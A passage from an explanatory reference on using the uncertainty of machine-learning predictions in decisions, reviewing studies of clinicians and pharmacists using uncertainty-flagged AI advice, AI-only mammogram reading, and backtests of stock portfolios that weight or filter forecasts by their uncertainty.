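The model did better than the clinicians at triage, so hiding some of its predictions withheld good advice. At discharge, where the clinicians did better than the model, hiding predictions prevented most of the harm the model would have done, but switching the model off would have prevented all of it. Vanderbilt was the only site where clinicians did better with some predictions hidden than with no model, and the difference was just 0.009.

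These results depend heavily on the simulated behaviour. The researchers changed the 20% acceptance rate and found largely the same results, but they did not vary the other rules. A real clinician might also start to infer something when the model gives no advice. The records can also make a correct decision look like a mistake, as when a nurse rightly marks a patient as urgent and quick treatment prevents a bad outcome.

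The uncertainty came from a "virtual ensemble", which treats parts of a single decision-tree model as separate models. This method is at best a rough approximation of a posterior. The study did not compare it with a simple cutoff on the model's predicted probability.

### Mammograms that AI reads alone

AI already reduces the work of reading mammograms in some screening programmes. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, about 90% of exams went to one radiologist with AI support instead of the usual two. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, this reduced the reading workload by 44%, and the programme found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without AI. But a radiologist still looked at every exam, and the trial did not test using uncertainty to flag exams.

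Verboom and colleagues studied a bolder arrangement, in which no radiologist sees the exams that AI is confident about. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the work. The researchers used 41,469 past exams from the Dutch screening programme. For each exam, the AI system produced a score for the probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. The hybrid strategy worked as follows:

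- If the uncertainty was above a cutoff, two radiologists read the exam as usual.
- If the uncertainty and the cancer score were both low, AI declared the exam normal.
- If the uncertainty was low but the cancer score was high, AI recalled the woman for more tests.

The researchers chose both cutoffs on half of the data and tested them on the other half. The table compares the hybrid with the usual practice and with two alternatives that *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports:

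| Strategy | Exams that radiologists read | Cancers found per 1,000 exams | Women recalled per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Hybrid with uncertainty | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.7 |
| AI dismisses low scores, radiologists read the rest | 91.1% | Similar | Similar |
| AI alone | None | Similar | 52.8 |

The flag separated reliable predictions from less reliable ones. The AI system's AUROC was 0.96 on exams where its uncertainty was low and 0.87 on the others. On the low-uncertainty exams it found 85.4% of the cancers, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hybrid missed one cancer that screening had found, an early, non-invasive tumour in a 52-year-old woman. The AI system had classed her exam as normal with low uncertainty, and one of the two original radiologists had also judged it normal.

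The full dataset contained 332 screen-detected cancers, which leaves only about 166 for the test half. That may be too few to reveal a modest drop in detection. All the exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. The saving in radiologists' time may also be less than 38%, because the exams left for them may take longer to read. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have an uncertain result, so they would benefit less from the faster process.

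Bayesian methods contributed little to this success. Verboom and colleagues tried eight measures of uncertainty, some from Monte Carlo dropout and some from the network's ordinary output, and the simpler ones worked at least as well. The best was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region of the breast. Like the entropy in the retinopathy test, it doesn't measure how much the results differ between dropout runs.

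The comparison with the 91.1% strategy also overstates the value of the uncertainty measure. In that strategy, AI could dismiss exams but not recall anyone, so no extra detections offset the cancers it dismissed. In the hybrid strategy, AI could also recall women whose cancers the radiologists had overlooked.

*TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate measure of uncertainty. Its network scores each image, and a woman's exam gets the highest score among her images. AI dismisses the exam if this score is below a cutoff. During training, the researchers repeatedly recalculated the cutoff and penalised the network when images with cancer scored close to it.

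The researchers tested the method on 5,997 Canadian exams, 149 of which showed cancer, and on 11,913 exams from the United States and Australia. On the Canadian exams, the AI could dismiss 19.7% while leaving at least 98% of the cancers for radiologists to review. An ordinary version of the network could not meet the 98% target. On the American and Australian exams, the new training raised the share of dismissed exams from 7.0% to 14.3%. When the network was trained on those exams and tested on the Canadian ones, it could dismiss 13.0%. The researchers did not compare the plain score with a Bayesian measure.

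Shafie and colleagues also calculate a 99% upper confidence limit on the cancer rate among the dismissed exams. This limit applies to the group and doesn't measure how certain the prediction is for a particular woman. It also depends on the number of exams. Dismissing 19.7% of the Canadian exams would cover about 1,180 women, two of whom could have cancer under the 98% target. With two cancers, the observed rate would be 1.7 per 1,000, but the upper limit would be about 7 per 1,000.

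## What clinicians do when they see a flag

In Brown and colleagues' simulation, clinicians kept their original decision whenever the software hid a prediction. Real clinicians might become more cautious, lose trust in the model, or assume that no prediction means no disease.

Few experiments have examined how clinicians respond to uncertainty flags. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice, and only two tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was. In one, clinicians' diagnoses improved, but they got worse when the AI reported high certainty, possibly because the clinicians relied on it too much. In the other, explanations of uncertain advice helped experts but not non-experts.

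Jackson and colleagues distinguish between clinicians' attitudes to AI (such as trust), their decisions to accept or reject its advice, and their accuracy when using it. Only five of the 45 studies they reviewed measured all three. Greater trust is harmful when the advice is wrong, so they recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept advice only when it deserves to be accepted.

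### A histogram for pharmacists

Before a pharmacy dispenses a bottle of pills, a pharmacist checks that it contains the right drug. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI advice for this task with 30 US pharmacists. The pharmacists compared a photograph of each filled bottle with a reference image, then accepted or rejected the bottle. Each checked 100 bottles alone and another 100 with AI advice, and 24 bottles in each set held the wrong drug.

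The advice came from a Bayesian neural network that used Monte Carlo dropout to make 50 predictions for each photograph. Half of the pharmacists saw only four boxes, which showed whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. Four green boxes meant "accept", and anything else meant "reject". The other half also saw a histogram of the 50 probabilities the network gave for its identification of the drug. A single green bar meant the network was confident in all 50 runs, and a flat spread of colours meant the runs disagreed.

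The network normally identifies more than 98% of drugs correctly, but the researchers added errors so that the pharmacists would see enough of them. The advice was wrong for 18 of the 100 bottles, with 16 recommendations to reject a correct drug and two to approve a wrong one.

Overall, the pharmacists made the right decision 91.3% of the time without help, 94.2% with plain advice and 93.1% with the histogram. The histogram therefore did not improve total accuracy compared with plain advice, but it changed the kinds of mistakes that pharmacists made. The table shows how often they decided correctly:

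| AI advice | Bottles per pharmacist | No help | Plain advice | With histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly rejects a wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Rightly approves a correct drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly approves a wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrongly rejects a correct drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The "no help" figures are averages for all wrong drugs and all correct drugs, and they come from a different set of photographs.)

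Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram protected pharmacists from advice to approve a wrong drug. But each group had only 15 pharmacists, who each saw two such bottles, so the figures of 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. The standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. Even if the effect is real, the histogram only brought performance back to about the level of pharmacists without help, who rejected 81.2% of wrong drugs.

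Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025) studied the same 30 pharmacists in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* and report that the histogram also showed high certainty for those two bottles, where the AI approved a wrong drug. These were the most dangerous errors in the experiment, and a flag based on the spread of the 50 runs would have missed them.

The evidence is stronger that the histogram helped when the AI rightly rejected a wrong drug. Each group made 330 of these decisions, and the histogram group got about 14 more right. For 16 of the 22 bottles, the histogram showed a wide spread of colours. One pharmacist told the researchers that seeing red in the histogram led to a second check. The uncertainty shown in the histogram and the advice to reject both gave pharmacists a reason to look again.

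The main drawback was that pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected 5.9% of the correct drugs that the AI had approved, compared with 0.8% for those who saw plain advice. The histogram was solid green for all of these bottles, so it gave no specific reason for doubt. Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram made pharmacists more aware that the AI could be wrong, and therefore more cautious. Alternatively, existing differences between the groups may explain the result. The histogram group was about seven years younger on average and included five hospital pharmacists, compared with one in the other group. The 5.9% is about 53 rejections in 900 decisions, so a few very cautious people could account for much of it.

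Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. The results imply these numbers of mistakes per 100 bottles:

| | Wrong drugs accepted | Correct drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Plain advice | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| With histogram | 1.2 | 5.7 |

Compared with plain advice, the histogram prevented about one dangerous mistake for every two needless rejections it caused. This tradeoff looks worthwhile, because a needless rejection usually leads to a second check, while a wrong drug can put a patient in hospital.

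But real pharmacies fill far fewer than 24% of bottles with the wrong drug. Suppose the share is 2% and the AI's advice is always right. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, the histogram would cause about 58 needless rejections for each extra wrong drug they caught. Pharmacists might well become less cautious after seeing thousands of solid green bars, but the trial was too short to show this.

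Two papers from the trial reach different conclusions about which display is better. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025) tracked the pharmacists' eye movements and found that they looked at the photograph of the filled bottle for a median of 0.92 seconds with the histogram and 0.80 seconds with plain advice. Tsai and colleagues interpret the longer look as extra mental effort and favour the plain display. Lester and colleagues favour the histogram, partly because pharmacists who saw it made their decisions 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster on average, depending on the type of advice. Looking longer at the pills is not necessarily a drawback, since checking them is the pharmacist's job. The number of wrong drugs caught is a better basis for choosing a display than either measure of time.

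### Trust in the pharmacist trial

After each bottle, the pharmacists learned whether their decision was right and rated their trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues found that trust at the end of the experiment was higher in the histogram group, with a p-value of 0.04 on a one-sided test. An ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.07, so the evidence is weak. Average trust over the whole experiment was 77 out of 100 with the histogram and 70 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

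The histogram had a clearer effect on how trust changed from one bottle to the next. Trust rose more in the histogram group when the AI rightly approved a drug. It also fell more in that group when the AI approved a wrong drug, probably because the histogram had shown high certainty. Both changes are reasonable responses to the evidence.

But trust also fell in the histogram group after the AI rightly rejected a wrong drug, whereas it rose in the plain-advice group. The pharmacists seem to have responded to the wide spread in the histogram, even though they had just learned that the bottle held the wrong drug. A network may be unsure which of two drugs is in a bottle and still be right to reject it, because neither is the prescribed one. For this task, a more useful display would show the probability that the bottle contains the prescribed drug.

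The group with higher trust at the end was slightly less accurate overall, so a survey of trust alone would have been misleading about which display worked better. Pharmacists at work rarely find out straight away whether a decision was right, so their trust may adjust much more slowly than in the trial.

### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested what happens when software hides an unreliable prediction and notifies the clinician that it has done so. They recruited 259 hospital clinicians, about three quarters of them physicians and most of the rest physician assistants or nurse practitioners. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged which, if any, of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)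 were contributing, and chose treatments.

Each clinician saw three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave a separate score for each condition. One randomly chosen group saw every score. For the other group, the software replaced certain scores with the message "the model defers to you". Before starting, clinicians in this group had to correctly answer a question testing whether they understood that the message did not mean the condition was absent.

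The researchers chose which predictions to hide. Of the AI's 135 predictions for 45 patients, they picked 28 whose average accuracy was only 10%. The table shows how the clinicians did on those 28:

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
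| Present conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Showing clinicians wrong predictions clearly did harm, which fits earlier evidence. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, reported on an experiment in which systematically biased predictions cut clinicians' accuracy by more than 11%, and explaining the AI's reasoning did not prevent the drop. Hiding the predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy but only about half of the lost treatment accuracy.

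When the software hid a prediction, the clinicians also made different mistakes than they did without AI. They wrongly diagnosed fewer absent conditions but missed more of the conditions that were present. The rate of missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that could be due to chance. Missed treatments had a statistically significant relative increase of 35%. Simulations often assume that clinicians will act as if the AI did not exist. Here, that assumption was roughly right for diagnostic accuracy but wrong for missed treatments.

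Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the question they had answered. Others may have focused on the conditions whose scores they could see. If the AI gave heart failure a high score and withheld its score for pneumonia, heart failure would come to mind more easily. The message may also have made the case seem harder and led clinicians to reason more slowly, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate these cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI. The experiment cannot establish which explanation is right.

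The comparison with no AI is also weaker than the comparison between the two AI groups, because every clinician saw the cases without AI first, and tiredness or practice could have affected the later ones. Only the choice between showing and hiding predictions was randomized. In that comparison, hiding wrong predictions clearly reduced false diagnoses, from 43% to 21%, but did not reduce missed diagnoses, which were 44% and 46%.

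Physician assistants and nurse practitioners seemed to rely on the AI more than physicians did. Their diagnostic accuracy fell from 72% to 51% when they saw the AI's incorrect predictions, while physicians' accuracy fell from 65% to 59%. Hiding those predictions raised accuracy to 66% for physician assistants and nurse practitioners and 63% for physicians. The study was too small to test whether these differences were real.

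### How good a flag must be before hiding helps

The flag in this experiment was close to ideal, because about 90% of the predictions it hid were wrong. Real flags also hide many correct predictions. In the earlier invented example with 1,000 patients, only 37% of the most uncertain tenth of predictions were wrong, and only 30% of the most uncertain fifth.

Hiding correct predictions has a cost. The other 107 predictions in the experiment were 91% accurate, and seeing them raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 85%. (It rose to 86% in the group that had some scores hidden, so the messages did not stop those clinicians from using the scores they could see.)

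These figures give a rough estimate of when hiding predictions is worthwhile. Hiding a set that was 90% wrong raised accuracy by 8 points. Hiding a set that was 9% wrong would presumably lower it by 5 points, because clinicians would return to their accuracy without AI. A straight line between these two results crosses zero when about 40% of the hidden predictions are wrong. By this estimate, hiding the most uncertain predictions in the invented example would do slightly more harm than good, even though the flag catches errors far better than chance.

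The exact figure would differ for other clinicians and diseases, and it weights missed illnesses and false diagnoses equally. Hiding doubtful predictions did not reduce missed illnesses, so it looks less attractive if those are the worse error. A hospital could instead show the doubtful prediction with a warning, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this.

### More trust and faster reading

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI model that outlines infected tissue on spine scans. Surgeons can use the outline to plan how much tissue to remove. The model also used Monte Carlo dropout to produce a coloured map of where its outline was uncertain. Nine physicians each assessed 30 scans, 15 with the map and 15 without it.

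With the map, the physicians' average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the time they spent on each scan fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among the least experienced physicians, although there were only three at each level of seniority. The physicians also rated the quality of the outlines higher, at 3.7 instead of 3.4. The map doesn't change the outlines, so the higher ratings suggest that it made outlines of similar quality look better.

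Duan and colleagues did not measure whether the physicians caught more errors. More trust and faster reading are benefits if the outlines are good, but they could also be signs of over-reliance. In four of five cases where the model had obviously failed, the uncertainty map highlighted the area the model got wrong. But about one in ten outlines with average uncertainty below the chosen cutoff still overlapped too little with a radiologist's outline to count as reliable. A physician who reads these scans faster because the map looks reassuring could miss such errors. To test this, researchers would need to compare outlines that physicians had corrected with the radiologist's.

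### Accepting wrong predictions despite a score

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) asked five medical experts to judge an AI's individual classifications of nine blood cell images, each shown with an uncertainty score. Three classifications were correct with low uncertainty, three wrong with high uncertainty, and three wrong with low uncertainty. The score, which was not Bayesian, measured how badly a second network reconstructed the image from the features the first network had used.

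The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses (40%), and Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone do not prevent over-reliance. But half of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which encouraged the experts to accept them. If most of the 12 mistakes involved these predictions, the main problem was misleading scores rather than experts ignoring high ones. The paper does not report how many did. It also had no group that judged the images without scores, so we cannot tell whether the scores increased or reduced over-reliance.

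The experts then saw which parts of each image had made the AI's prediction uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, the experts became more confident in a wrong answer, saying that the highlighted areas matched their own doubts. A doctor can therefore come to trust a wrong prediction because its explanation seems sensible.

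### Asking doctors to judge the AI for themselves

If flags are unreliable, a hospital might instead remind doctors to question the AI. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested this approach with 20 physicians at a Japanese university. The physicians read 20 medical histories, each with ten possible diagnoses suggested by an AI system, and had three minutes per case to give up to three diagnoses of their own. The AI's list included the correct diagnosis in half of the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list.

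The physicians who answered the question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. With ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect.

The question was of little use because the physicians usually said the correct diagnosis was on the list, even when it was missing. They said it was there in 151 of 200 answers, although it was there in only 100. They recognised the correct diagnosis 87% of the time when it was listed, but noticed its absence only 36% of the time when it was not. Afterwards, these physicians estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, compared with 45% in the other group, although this difference could be due to chance.

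The physicians received no information about how reliable each list was, so the experiment did not test uncertainty displays. It does suggest that they could not easily judge the reliability themselves. When they judged a list correctly, they made the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. This doesn't prove that better judgement of the AI would improve diagnosis, because a physician who already knows the answer can easily check whether it is on the list. Sakamoto and colleagues note that an earlier study with simulated drones had better results when the system warned people that they were trusting it too much.

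### A planned trial of 95% intervals

None of these experiments showed clinicians a 95% interval around a patient's risk, the most common way to report uncertainty in a clinical prediction. A trial at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) is designed to do so. According to UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, the researchers plan to recruit 100 physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The trial's page lists it as not yet accepting participants.

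Each participant will read eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness and estimate the probability of five possible diagnoses. They will then see an AI prediction and revise their estimates. The prediction will come with or without a 95% interval, and in one of two forms. The first is an ordinary probability from the AI. The second combines the AI's evidence with the clinician's own first estimate, using Bayes' rule:

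odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the AI's result is in patients with the illness as in patients without it. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance of a blood clot in the lung, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the likelihood ratio is 6, the odds become 6 to 4, or a probability of 60%. A doctor who started at 5% would end up at 24%. With an ordinary AI probability, doctors have to work out how much to revise their estimates.

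The two choices make four formats, and each participant will see two cases in each. Half of the predictions will be deliberately misleading, so the trial can test both whether intervals help clinicians resist bad advice and whether they improve overall accuracy. UCSF estimates that 100 participants would give the trial about an 86% chance of detecting an effect of the size assumed in its simulations.

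The researchers will write the AI predictions in advance instead of using a real model, so the result will depend on the intervals they choose. If the misleading predictions have wide intervals, the trial will test a flag that correctly warns of errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did. If they have narrow intervals, it will test what happens when the AI is confidently wrong, like the one that approved the wrong drugs in the pharmacist trial. The main outcome is diagnostic accuracy, but participants will also choose and rank further tests and treatments. Those choices may reveal more about the value of an interval, because a doctor who sees a wide one should often order another test before settling on a diagnosis.

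## Stock forecasts and portfolios

A fund can set a fixed rule for responding to uncertainty, so nobody has to read an interval and decide how much to trust it. Researchers can then backtest the rule by calculating what it would have earned at past prices. All the results below come from backtests, not live trading.

### From forecasts to positions

Researchers usually test return forecasts with a long-short portfolio. Each month they sort the stocks by forecast return and split them into ten equal groups. They buy the top group and sell the bottom group short, which means borrowing the shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back for less. The profit is the average return of the top group minus that of the bottom group. A rise or fall in the whole market roughly cancels out, so the profit depends mainly on whether the forecasts put the stocks in the right order.

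An investor can respond to uncertainty by dropping stocks with uncertain forecasts, by ranking stocks on one end of an interval, or by holding smaller positions in uncertain stocks. Suppose a model makes these forecasts of four invented stocks' returns over cash next month:

| Stock | Forecast | Standard error | 95% range | Forecast after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2.0% | 1.2 points | −0.4% to 4.4% | 0.40% |
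| X | 1.5% | 0.3 points | 0.9% to 2.1% | 1.20% |
| Y | −0.5% | 0.2 points | −0.9% to −0.1% | −0.45% |
| Z | −0.9% | 0.8 points | −2.5% to 0.7% | −0.32% |

An investor who takes one position on each side using only the forecasts buys W and shorts Z. A cautious investor might instead buy X, whose range has the highest lower end, and short Y, whose range has the lowest upper end. Dropping the less certain stock from each half of the list also leaves X and Y. If the investor keeps all four stocks and makes each position proportional to 1 divided by its standard error, X gets 80% of the money on the buying side and Y gets 80% on the shorting side.

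Taken at face value, the forecasts imply a profit of 2.0% from the cautious choice, X and Y, and 2.9% from W and Z. The cautious choice makes sense only if the extreme forecasts are partly wrong. In a long list they usually are, because a stock can reach the top through a high expected return or a large forecast error.

A prior takes care of this. Suppose the true expected returns of stocks are spread around zero with a standard deviation τ of 0.6 points, and each forecast is the true value plus an error with standard deviation s. The posterior mean is then

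forecast × τ² / (τ² + s²)

This gives the last column of the table. W's forecast shrinks by four fifths and X's by only one fifth, so buying X and shorting Y now has the higher expected profit, 1.65% against 0.72%.

If the model's forecasts are already good posterior means, though, shrinking them again counts the same uncertainty twice. An investor who cares only about the average return should then rank stocks by the unadjusted forecasts, just as a doctor who must decide now needs only the average risk. Neural networks trained with a penalty on large weights already shrink their forecasts to some extent, and whether a further adjustment helps can only be determined by testing it on data.

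### A Bayesian network's most confident forecasts

The most detailed Bayesian test is Allena's, which covers 26,667 US stocks from March 1957 to December 2016. It used a neural network with three hidden layers and 176 inputs, including company size, past returns and the state of the economy. Allena trained the network on data from 1957 to 1974, used 1975 to 1986 to choose its settings, and tested it on 1987 to 2016, refitting it every year. Monte Carlo dropout gave 100 forecasts for each stock each month, and Allena used their standard deviation as the standard error.

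These are standard errors for a stock's expected return, not for the return itself. Nobody observes expected returns, so Allena could check the intervals' coverage only in simulated markets. There, the 95% intervals contained the true expected return 95% to 99% of the time, and the 50% intervals contained it 44% to 62% of the time.

A portfolio's standard error also depends on how the network's errors on different stocks are correlated. If 100 forecasts each have a standard error of 1 point and their errors are independent, the average forecast has a standard error of 0.1 points. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3, that standard error rises to 0.55 points. Allena therefore switches off the same units for every stock in each dropout run, so that the portfolio's standard error includes errors shared by many stocks. The basic version of the network has a normal prior on its weights.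 Liao and colleagues also credit Allena with a new prior that accounts for the strong dependence between stocks.

Allena explains the trading rule with a theoretical result for four stocks. Two have the same high expected return and two the same low one, and the forecasts are unbiased and independent. The investor sorts the stocks by forecast into a top pair and a bottom pair. If each pair contains one high-return and one low-return stock, a conventional portfolio that holds all four earns nothing on average. A "confident" portfolio keeps only the more precisely forecast stock in each pair, which is more likely to be in the correct pair. Allena proves that the confident portfolio's expected return is never lower than the conventional portfolio's. The proof allows only two levels of expected return, so it does not cover a stock whose forecast is uncertain but whose true return is far above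 all the others.

In the backtest, the confident portfolio starts from the top and bottom tenths of stocks by forecast. It then keeps the tenth of each group with the highest confidence, which Allena defines as the size of the forecast divided by its standard error. With about 6,000 stocks, that leaves roughly 60 on each side. Because a large forecast raises this ratio, the confident portfolio also has higher forecasts on average. Allena therefore built a matched portfolio, which ignores standard errors but has the same average forecast. The table shows average monthly returns, along with the annual Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns:

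| Portfolio | Equal weights: return | Sharpe ratio | Return after costs | Weighted by company size: return | Sharpe ratio | Return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.52% | 1.50 | 1.9% | 1.48% | 0.90 | 0.8% |
| Matched | 3.07% | 1.58 | 2.3% | 1.73% | 0.90 | 0.9% |
| Confident | 3.61% | 1.75 | 2.7% | 2.21% | 1.09 | 1.3% |
| Least confident | 2.35% | 1.18 | 1.4% | 1.31% | 0.55 | 0.4% |

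The Sharpe ratios exclude trading costs. To calculate returns after costs, Allena subtracts 0.5% for every 100% of the portfolio that changes each month, a rough rule from earlier research.

Higher forecasts account for about half of the confident portfolio's advantage over the conventional one when stocks are weighted equally, and about a third when they are weighted by size. The rest comes from using the standard errors, and amounts to 0.54 points a month with equal weights and 0.48 with size weights. A test that redraws 24-month blocks of past returns gives p-values of 0.03 and 0.09 for these gains, so the evidence is stronger for the equal-weighted portfolio and suggestive for the size-weighted one. After trading costs, the gains fall to between 0.3 and 0.4 points a month because the confident portfolio trades more.

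A real fund would probably keep less than this. The network was most confident about small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade, but the cost rule applies the same rate to every stock. The gain doesn't depend entirely on the smallest companies, however. When Allena repeated the test without them, the size-weighted confident portfolio earned 2.07% a month before costs and its matched portfolio earned 1.58%. The same cost rule would cut these to about 1.1% and 0.8%.

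Allena also tried the rule on a simple linear model with 15 inputs, where confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The top tenth of its forecasts by confidence explained less of the variation in returns than some lower-confidence groups. This fits the earlier point that bias, which a standard error does not measure, causes more of the error in simple models. HPE Data Science Institute's *Machine Learning Models for Return Forecasts* describes a later version of the work, which also computes standard errors for several penalised linear models.

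### Investors who stay out

Liao and colleagues construct confidence intervals for neural network forecasts in two ways, neither of them Bayesian. The first relies on their proof that, in large samples, a network's forecast has the same distribution of errors as a forecast from a simpler method with an exact formula, such as a regression on waves of different frequencies. An analyst can therefore compute the standard error for the simpler method and apply it to the network. The second is a bootstrap that saves computation by starting from the trained network and training it for only a few more steps on each redrawn dataset.

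Their theorem also shows why forecasts can be uncertain even with a large panel of stocks. The forecast error is close to an average, across months, of shocks that affect many stocks at once. The standard error therefore falls with the square root of the number of months, and adding more stocks to each month does little to reduce it. Going from 30 years of data to 60 would cut the standard error by about 29%. In simulations, methods that ignored the dependence between stocks badly understated the uncertainty. The proof does not cover networks with far more parameters than observations.

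The investor in this study plans for the worst expected return inside the interval. For a single stock with forecast m, an interval from m − q to m + q, return volatility σ and the investor's aversion to risk γ, the best share of wealth w to invest maximises

w × m − q × |w| − ½ × γ × σ² × w²

The middle term is the penalty for uncertainty. Without it, the investor holds m / (γσ²). With it, the answer has three cases:

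- If m is greater than q, buy (m − q) / (γσ²).
- If m is less than −q, short (|m| − q) / (γσ²).
- Otherwise, hold nothing.

Stocks A and B from the start of this reference each had a forecast of 1%. With volatility of 10% a month and γ = 2, an investor who ignores uncertainty would put half of their wealth in either one. For A, q is 0.8 points, so the cautious investor holds only 10%. For B, q is 2.9 points, which is larger than the forecast, so the investor stays out. Liao and colleagues call the range of forecasts that keeps the investor out the "non-participation" region, and it widens as uncertainty grows. With many stocks, the problem becomes a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of each position. Investors often use such penalties as a practical fix for unstable portfolios, and this result gives the penalties an economic justification.

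The decision to stay out depends on the investor's attitude as well as the interval. An ordinary Bayesian investor adds the epistemic variance to the noise variance and uses the total in place of σ². The holding would then be almost the same for both stocks, 49.9% for A and 48.9% for B, because the noise in a single stock is much larger than the forecast error. Forecast error becomes important in a large portfolio. If the noise in 100 stocks like B is independent, it averages down to 1 point, but a shared forecast error of 1.5 points does not average down.

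In backtests, the cautious portfolios of individual stocks had higher Sharpe ratios than portfolios that ignored uncertainty. Liao and colleagues also tested a portfolio that buys only stocks whose expected returns are significantly above zero. It takes no short positions, so it is suitable for a mutual fund. If 3,000 stocks all had expected returns of zero, a test with a 2.5% error rate would pick about 75 of them, so the method limits the expected share of such false discoveries among the stocks it picks. The resulting portfolio had higher average returns than its benchmarks and similar volatility. Liao and colleagues do not mention deducting trading costs in their summary of these results, so the gains are best read as before costs.

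### Does the interval have to be right?

*Uncertainty-Adjusted Sorting for Asset Pricing with Machine Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, also not Bayesian. Without changing the forecasting model, it sorts stocks by the ends of their prediction ranges instead of by the forecasts. In backtests on US stocks with many kinds of machine-learning model, this improved on ordinary sorting, especially for flexible models. The gain came mainly from lower volatility, and from differences in uncertainty between stocks rather than changes in uncertainty over time. The paper's summary doesn't report returns after trading costs.

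The gains persisted even when the ranges used incomplete or wrongly specified information about uncertainty. The four-stock example shows how this can happen. X overtakes W as the stock to buy once the investor subtracts more than 0.56 standard errors from each forecast, and Y overtakes Z as the stock to short once the investor adds more than 0.67. If the model's standard errors were half their correct size, its 95% ranges would cover the true values only about 68% of the time, but the investor would still buy X and short Y.

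Sorting stocks depends more on getting the order of their uncertainties right than on getting the amounts right. An error that affects one stock is therefore more serious than one that affects all stocks alike. If the model wrongly gave stock W a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, W's range would start at 1.6% and the investor would buy it.

The width of the interval matters when the investor compares the interval with a fixed value. The cautious investor in the previous section buys A because its range starts just above zero. If A's true standard error were 0.6 points instead of 0.4, the range would start at −0.2% and the right choice would be to hold nothing. Calibration also matters for deciding how much to borrow, or whether a forecast gain exceeds the cost of trading. So the result of Liu and colleagues supports using rough intervals to sort stocks, but not to make decisions like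 these.

Ranges built from past forecast errors are wide for stocks with volatile returns, so a rule that avoids stocks with wide ranges will tend to lower a portfolio's volatility even if the ranges do not identify which forecasts are wrong. Comparing this rule with one that sorts stocks by volatility alone would help to show whether the ranges add information about forecast errors.

### Sizing positions by uncertainty

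Investors can sort stocks to choose which ones to hold, and they can also use uncertainty to decide how much of each to hold. A common rule makes each position proportional to the expected gain divided by the variance. If two trades have the same expected gain but one has twice the standard deviation, that one gets a quarter as much money as the other.

In the Oxford thesis *Topics in Bayesian machine learning for finance*, Spears (2024) used predictive uncertainty to trade Eurodollar futures, which are contracts on US dollar interest rates. The study, first published in 2021, used a neural network to predict very short-term price moves from the orders waiting in the market. The network estimated the aleatoric uncertainty of each forecast directly, and an approximate Bayesian method estimated the epistemic uncertainty. Spears then scaled the trades by these estimates. In backtests on data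 held out from training, this did better than trading without uncertainty or sizing trades by a common market-based measure. The study also compares results under transaction costs, which matter a great deal for a strategy that trades within the day.

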